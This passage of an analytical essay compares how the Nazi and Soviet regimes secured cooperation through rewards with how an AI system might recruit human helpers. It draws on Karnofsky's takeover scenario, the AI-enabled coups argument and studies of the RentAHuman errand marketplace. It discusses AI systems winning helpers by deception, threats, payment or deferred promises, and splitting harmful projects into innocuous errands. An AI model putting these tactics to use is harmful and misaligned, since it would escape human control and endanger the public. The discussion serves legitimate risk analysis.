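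A Colombian rebel could join a militia that wanted fighters or take government benefits for leaving, but a German soldier in 1945 could only stay with his unit, surrender or hide. Even soldiers who had served only for material rewards might have stayed under those conditions, so the army's cohesion is weak evidence of belief.

### Theft inside the SS

Himmler also warned his SS officers at Posen against stealing from their victims. In the excerpt published by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, he said that the SS had handed all the victims' wealth to the state and that anyone who kept "as much as a single Mark" would die. He presented the murder as a moral right but the theft of a watch or a cigarette as corruption. He admitted that some men had stolen, though not many, but he had reason to understate the number.

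The ban on private looting was consistent with the regime's gifts of forests to its field marshals, because Hitler could take back an allowance but not hidden gold. A man living off his own loot depended less on his superiors and had something to hide from them.

Karl Koch, commandant of Buchenwald concentration camp from 1937 to 1941, is the best-known example. According to TracesOfWar's *Konrad Morgen*, Koch and a few associates had robbed, tortured and murdered prisoners without official permission. Konrad Morgen, an SS judge, built the case against him. JTA's *Former Nazi Official Testifies Against Koch* reported Morgen's later testimony that Koch had sold goods made by prisoners for "several million marks". Morgen also said that Koch had killed prisoners who he thought knew of his crimes. An SS court sentenced Koch to death, and an SS firing squad shot him at Buchenwald on 5 April 1945,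 as the Americans approached.

Koch had joined the party before it came to power, and he killed more people than his orders required, so his thefts do not show that he lacked conviction. He was evidently both greedy and a believer, and he had unusual opportunities to steal.

Morgen testified at Nuremberg on 8 August 1946 that his work led him to Auschwitz after customs officers traced smuggled gold to people at the camp (*Transcript for IMT*, Harvard Law School Library). His assignment covered only corruption. He said he could not prosecute the gassings because Hitler had ordered them, so he pursued the perpetrators for killings outside those orders. He charged Maximilian Grabner, the head of the camp's political section, with 2,000 murders. Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2015), in *Konrad Morgen*, credit him with convicting several commandants.

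Lawyers defending the SS had called Morgen as a witness, and it suited them to show that the organization punished its own criminals. He made serious errors in its favour, telling the court that the gas chambers were at Monowitz, when they were at Birkenau, and that the SS as such had nothing to do with the extermination. His account of Koch is more reliable, since the SS did execute Koch. Even so, Koch's case shows how little the SS courts protected prisoners, because a commandant could kill them without being punished as long as he followed orders and stole nothing.

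### Soviet refugees after the war

Germany's defeat ended Nazi rule too abruptly to show whether its beneficiaries would have stayed loyal once the rewards stopped. Researchers could question people who had left the Soviet system while it still existed. In 1950 and 1951 a Harvard team interviewed more than 700 Soviet citizens who had ended the war in the West and had not gone home, and collected about 2,700 questionnaires. Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer published the main results in *The Soviet Citizen* (1959).

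About three-quarters of the administrators and professionals said they had been satisfied with their jobs, compared with about a quarter of unskilled workers and one in eight peasants. Many of those professionals belonged to the promoted generation. Hostility to the regime depended less on occupation than on whether the police had arrested the respondent or a family member, so people could value the careers the state had given them and still hate the regime.

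Many refugees who detested Stalin still wanted the state to provide free schooling and medical care and to own heavy industry. Everyone received these benefits, and approving of them had not made the refugees loyal to the rulers.

The sample consists of people who refused to return, so it overstates hostility. It can also distort the comparison between groups, which the researchers trusted more than the overall level of hostility. In an invented example, 80 percent of those hostile to the regime stay in the West, but only 2 percent of the loyal do.

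| | Privileged | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet citizens abroad in 1945 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hostile to the regime | 100 | 400 |
| Hostile people who stay abroad | 80 | 320 |
| Loyal people who stay abroad | 18 | 12 |
| Hostile share of those who stay | 82% | 96% |

Privilege cuts hostility by 30 points in the whole group, from 40 to 10 percent, but by only 14 points among the refugees. Because most of the satisfied officials had gone home, the Harvard interviews may make rewards look less effective than they were.

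The Soviet Interview Project, a later American survey, questioned about 2,800 emigrants in the early 1980s. The Harvard team had found younger people more willing to accept the Soviet system than their parents. By the 1980s the young and the well educated, who had often benefited most from Soviet schooling, supported the system's political principles least. This reversal recalls the German soldiers' wives who came to regard their allowance as their due. However, most of these emigrants were Jews, whom the state had increasingly shut out of good posts, so they may not represent Soviet graduates in general.

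### Why so few officials defended the Soviet Union

The Soviet Communist Party still had about 15 million members in the summer of 1991. On 19 August the vice-president, the prime minister, the head of the KGB and the defence minister confined the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. They gave up within three days. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, suspended the party, and hardly any of its members came out to defend it.

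In *Stealing the State* (1998), the political scientist Steven Solnick compares the Soviet collapse to a bank run. Gorbachev's reforms gave local officials more control over state property and made it harder for Moscow to see what they did with it. When some began taking it and went unpunished, others concluded that they should do the same before nothing was left.

The party's youth league, the Komsomol, is one of his main examples. Soviet factories held much of their money as bank credits that they could use to pay other state bodies but could not withdraw as cash. From 1987, centres run by the Komsomol could accept these credits for research or technical work, pay people in cash and keep a share. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, later Russia's richest man, started in one of these centres. Factory directors could do something similar by selling goods at low state prices to private cooperatives they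 controlled, which resold them for much more.

Suppose an official expects his post and its privileges to be worth 100 to him over the rest of his career if the system lasts, and nothing if it falls. He could take state assets worth 40 now. If the state would certainly catch him and impose a penalty worth 30, he gains only 10 by stealing, so he won't steal if he thinks the system has more than a 10 percent chance of lasting. Without the penalty, he steals once he thinks the chance is below 40 percent. Each colleague who steals makes that chance look smaller, so theft can spread even if no official wants the system to fall.

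*Revolution from Above* (1997), by the economist David Kotz and the journalist Fred Weir, goes further, arguing that much of the elite had come to prefer capitalism because it promised them ownership. They cite a June 1991 study of the Moscow elite in which about three-quarters favoured a capitalist economy. The group was small, and enthusiasm for the market was strongest in Moscow. Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White (1996) later found that about 60 percent of Russia's new business elite had come from the nomenklatura.

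That figure shows who gained but doesn't explain why they had acted. The engineers promoted in 1938 had also gained from a purge they did not start. The people who did best in the 1990s were often deputies or youth league organizers, while many senior party secretaries lost their posts. Nationalism also drew officials away from Moscow. In Ukraine and elsewhere, party leaders could become heads of independent states, which offered power as well as property.

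The men who led the August 1991 coup had some of the best flats, cars and clinics in the country, and they tried to save the system, perhaps because they had the most to lose, or perhaps because they believed in it. Their subordinates hesitated to shoot, and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, withdrew the troops after three young men died in the streets.

Stephen Kotkin, a historian of the Soviet Union, agrees in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that officials plundered the state, but he gives more weight to Gorbachev's beliefs. Gorbachev thought socialism could be made humane, and in 1988 he broke up the central party office that supervised the lower committees. Officials who might have organized resistance no longer had anyone to give them orders. Kotkin sees the plunder as more a result of that breakdown than its cause.

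## AI systems that hire and pay people

The coup of August 1991 failed partly because officers and officials did not do what its leaders needed. Every ruler described so far depended on such people. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that an AI system seeking power would also have to win people over, while others argue that AI will let a dictator manage with far fewer people. There is little evidence on either view, and most of it comes from a website where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can offer people paid errands.

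### Recruiting people or replacing them

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wrote *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) for his blog Cold Takes. In a scenario he calls "necessarily speculative", he assumes that many AI systems with roughly human abilities are working together to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they would want to. People could switch off the computers these systems run on, so the systems would need property out of their opponents' reach. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit people who would rent buildings and servers in their own names. They might recruit helpers through manipulation, deception or threats, or by sincerely promising to treat them better once in charge. They could also pay them with inventions or advice on making money.

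Deception would lower C, the cost of taking part; threats would raise F; and money and promises would raise R. Karnofsky does not list belief among the methods, but he says people often ask him whether an AI victory might be fine, since AI systems may have rights too. Someone who believed it would be fine might help the AI systems without any reward.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a leader seize power with less human help. Anyone seizing power has so far needed soldiers, police and officials, and enough of them could stop him by refusing to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need only systems that obeyed him, and he would have fewer people to reward, persuade or frighten.

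The two arguments may describe different stages. Until machines can do most physical work, an AI system and a dictator both need people to do it, and both would need fewer people as machines improved. This is an inference, and both arguments are forecasts.

### A marketplace for errands

In February 2026 the software engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman, where people list their skills, location and price. A user can connect an AI agent that searches the profiles, posts a task, picks a worker and releases the payment when proof of the work arrives. According to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* (AIs can already rent humans), the site charges the client an 18 percent commission on top of the worker's pay. Its terms make the client responsible for what the agent does and for paying the people it hires.

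In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 offers they could see on 20 February. They traced 99 of them (32.7 percent) to programs that sent offers directly to the site, and the other 204 to the ordinary web page. The median gap between automated offers was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes for offers made through the web page. One account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds.

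Such speed is good evidence that software was used but weak evidence that an AI system decided to hire anyone, because a person can write a short script that posts twenty advertisements. Mehta and Deshkumar call their figure a lower bound because a program can also operate the web page, but this makes it a lower bound on automation, not on independent decisions by AI. The automated share fell to 24.3 percent after the first week.

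Two coders sorted the suspicious offers into six kinds of abuse, including account fraud, impersonation, faking popularity on social media and gathering information about places and organizations. The six groups contain 35 offers, but the study's test of filtering rules includes 51 abusive offers, so the abusive share was between one in nine and one in six. Seven simple rules caught all 51 and wrongly flagged only one harmless offer. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling those same offers, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

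People were paying for abusive tasks long before AI agents could. *Bad Job* (2021), by Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino for the US Federal Trade Commission, described such tasks on small job sites. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30 percent of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse. RentAHuman's share was lower, though the studies may have counted abuse differently.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, looked at the site again on 31 May. Of the 779 listings that advertised a task, 676 were labelled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot. Nobody had checked the labels, and the 72 came from only 20 account names. In February the site had labelled nearly every offer as human, including all those from automated channels, so it is unclear from the two studies whether hiring by AI agents grew or shrank. Two rival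 marketplaces had almost no listings.

### How much of the work was real

The number of profiles on RentAHuman is a poor measure of how much work people get through it. The site claims more than 787,000 profiles, but Clubic notes that the counter does not show how many people have earned anything. On the site's page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims that it reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. If all that revenue had been commission at 18 percent, workers would have received about $111,000 a month, or 22 cents per registered user. They probably received less, because some of the revenue may have come from other charges.

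Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting figures for the share of places that workers filled. Their text appears to say 295 out of 12,049, or 2.4 percent, but one of their tables says 0.8 percent. Either way, very few applicants found work. One of the two researchers applied for a task himself, followed an Instagram page as the client asked and sent a screenshot. The client neither accepted his application nor paid him. By May, clients had cancelled 531 of the 981 listings in YeckehZaare's sample, though a cancelled listing does not mean that anyone had worked without pay.

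Reporters had similar experiences. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarizes two days that Reece Rogers of WIRED spent on the site. He asked for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him until he began applying for tasks. Those tasks all turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups. Futurism found that the successes on the site's front page were mostly people holding signs in public, including a man in Tokyo whose sign read that an AI had hired him to hold it.

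Researchers interviewed soon after the site's launch doubted that AI agents were the employers. In The Debrief's *Are AI Agents Hiring Humans to Do ‘Meatspace’ Tasks*, Chris Benner of the University of California, Santa Cruz, says that human operators instruct and fund the agents. The computer scientist Michael Wellman thought the site differed little from older job sites. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (the platform where AI agents can hire people), published on 8 October 2026, relays reporting by the Spanish newspaper El País. The founder told El País that people post most of the tasks. None of the four workers the newspaper interviewed had been hired by an AI, and one said he had worked without pay.

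So far, people have mostly used the marketplace to hire other people through an AI agent. Hundreds of thousands of people have also offered their labour there to an unknown employer, though signing up requires almost nothing of them.

### Which historical rewards an AI system could offer

Hardly anyone has tried having an AI system give out the kinds of rewards used in the 1930s and 1940s, so any account of how they would work is inference.

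Payment per task would be the easiest reward for an AI agent to copy, because the payer needs only money and a way to check the result. German officials checked the Henneicke Column's captives at a theatre in Amsterdam. An agent can ask for a photograph, which 37 percent of the May listings required. But the Column's bounty hunters also had the occupier's permission to break into homes and make arrests, which no online client can grant.

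Gifts to commanders require much larger sums, which Karnofsky thinks AI systems could earn by trading. Unlike Hitler, who paid his own generals, an AI system would be paying another government's. That would be bribery in Gambetta's strict sense, so the officer would be committing a crime that his government would have good reason to look for. The AI system also couldn't offer an estate like Guderian's, because only a state could expel the family who owned it.

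Rewarding people with promotions requires control of an employer. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reports that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, managed employees at a San Francisco store and dismissed one. An AI manager can therefore already take a job away, and could presumably give one. It has that power only because the people who run the store granted it, and they can revoke it. At a large firm, an AI manager could promote employees in return for services, as party committees did, and outsiders might find it hard to tell such promotions from deserved ones.

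Soviet privileges depended on shortage, whereas a worker in a market economy can buy butter with any employer's money. An AI system might offer something nobody else could sell, such as an invention or unusually good investment advice. But it could not take advice back from a disloyal helper, as the Soviet state could take back a flat. Access to a useful AI service would be easier to withdraw, though at present the company that runs the service controls that access.

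Benefits for a whole population and the sale of confiscated property both require a state. A tax cut requires a treasury, and someone who buys a stolen house to live in needs courts that will recognize him as the owner. An AI system could help a government do either, but the government would then be the one buying support.

### What the worker knows

A worker on RentAHuman may not know who is paying or why. The men who hunted Jews in Amsterdam knew both, and buyers at the Hamburg auctions could usually have found out whose furniture they were bidding for. In February, RentAHuman recorded 300 of the 303 posters as human, regardless of the channel their offers came through. Clients often want to know more about the worker, and in May 31 percent of the listings asked for proof of identity.

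An Iranian lawyer points out in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) that an AI agent has no legal identity, so it cannot be a party to a contract. An unpaid worker has to find the person or company behind it. The lawyer also worries that an agent could divide a harmful project into small, ordinary-looking errands and give each to a different person, none of whom would see the whole project.

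Dividing a job in this way lowers C, because people feel little guilt about something they do not know they are doing. The Nazi and Soviet governments also split up work, but the person at the end of the chain still had to load a family onto a truck. A payer who hides the purpose does not gain the loyalty and fear of defeat that those governments did. Workers cannot become loyal to someone they do not know they have helped, and they have no reason to fear the payer's defeat because they do not think of themselves as accomplices.

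### Promises of a better place later

The human allies Karnofsky describes would receive part of their reward only after the AI systems had won. This resembles the promise of the people's car, which savers could expect to receive only if Germany won the war. Suppose an AI system promises someone $1 million, and he thinks it has a 10 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50 percent chance of keeping its word. The promise has an expected value of $50,000, before he allows for the wait and the risk of prison. Some people might accept anyway because, as Przeworski noted, a tiny chance of something immense does not feel like a modest sum.

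The promise would also have to be selective. If the AI systems meant to treat all of humanity well, the reward would belong to G, and nobody would gain by helping. The AI systems would need to remember who had helped and treat those people better than the rest.

If AI systems offered people rewards for helping them seize power, the weakest point of the offer would be whether they would keep their word. Hitler went on paying his field marshals because he needed them the following month. Davidson and colleagues argue that rulers with capable AI could do without most people. The same would be true of victorious AI systems, which would then gain little by rewarding old helpers. RentAHuman holds the client's money until the work is done, so the worker need not trust the client, but no such third party would be left to enforce a bargain with whoever had seized power. The worker would also have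 to trust that the model making the promise would still be running years later, rather than replaced by its developer.

AI systems could make such promises more believable by first keeping many small ones or by paying part of the sum in advance. The promises would also become more valuable once victory looked likely, just as Nazi Party membership did in the spring of 1933. But help that arrives so late is worth less, because the outcome is nearly settled.

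### Cheap bargaining without police

A modern worker who turns down an offer can usually find another employer, whereas refusing a post in the Soviet Union could close off every good career. The police would also oppose an employer making suspicious offers today. Someone who receives such an offer can report it and normally faces no punishment, whereas a Pole who hid a Jewish family under the German occupation risked death. People who join only for money, the opportunists Weinstein describes, might well inform on their employer to the police for a reward.

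Payments leave traces too. RentAHuman uses ordinary cards and bank transfers. When the Iranian lawyer signed up, he saw a notice that the site's paid tasks were not available in his country. In February, 13 of the 303 offers were priced in cryptocurrency, which can be harder to trace to a person.

An AI system's main advantage would be low-cost bargaining. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could find partners, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. The Germans paid one rate for every captive and another to every field marshal, perhaps partly because individual bargaining takes time. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That would be enough to give each person worth recruiting his own negotiator.

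The invented town in the opening section can show how much this might save. The payer there wants 70 of the 100 men (the convinced, the wavering and the reluctant) and pays in whole units. An outside payer has no police or followers, so F and B are zero for everybody. The last row assumes that the men do not know what the job is for and that C falls to 1.

| Payer | Pay per man | Cost of 70 men |
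|---|---|---|
| Party officials, one rate | 6 | 420 |
| Party officials, separate rates | 0, 2 or 6 | 280 |
| Outside payer, one rate | 9 | 630 |
| Outside payer, separate rates | 7 or 9 | 570 |
| Outside payer, purpose hidden | 2 | 140 |

Party officials cut their costs by a third when they pay each group a separate rate. They save 60 units on the convinced men, who come for nothing, and 80 on the wavering, who come for 2 units instead of 6. The outside payer saves less than a tenth. Even with perfect bargaining, he spends more than officials who pay everyone the same, because he has to replace fear and belief with money. Hiding the purpose affects his costs far more than bargaining does.

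In practice the payer would not know the lowest pay each man would accept, and the men would have reason to ask for more. AI agents could help the payer estimate it. Shahidi and colleagues describe research in which an AI model could rank job offers for people based on a few sentences they wrote about the tasks they liked. But workers could also use agents to compare offers and hold out for better terms.

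AI agents can easily send many messages, which can also put people off. When Rogers hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic's office, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him, which he found unpleasant. If thousands of agents did the same, people might stop reading such offers, much as employers now struggle with several times as many job applications as before.

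Hiding a task's purpose from the people hired to do it helps only when the task looks harmless, as photographing a shopfront does. The purpose of arresting a family or shooting prisoners cannot be hidden, so an AI system without a state behind it would have to pay people enough to overcome both their guilt and their fear of the law.
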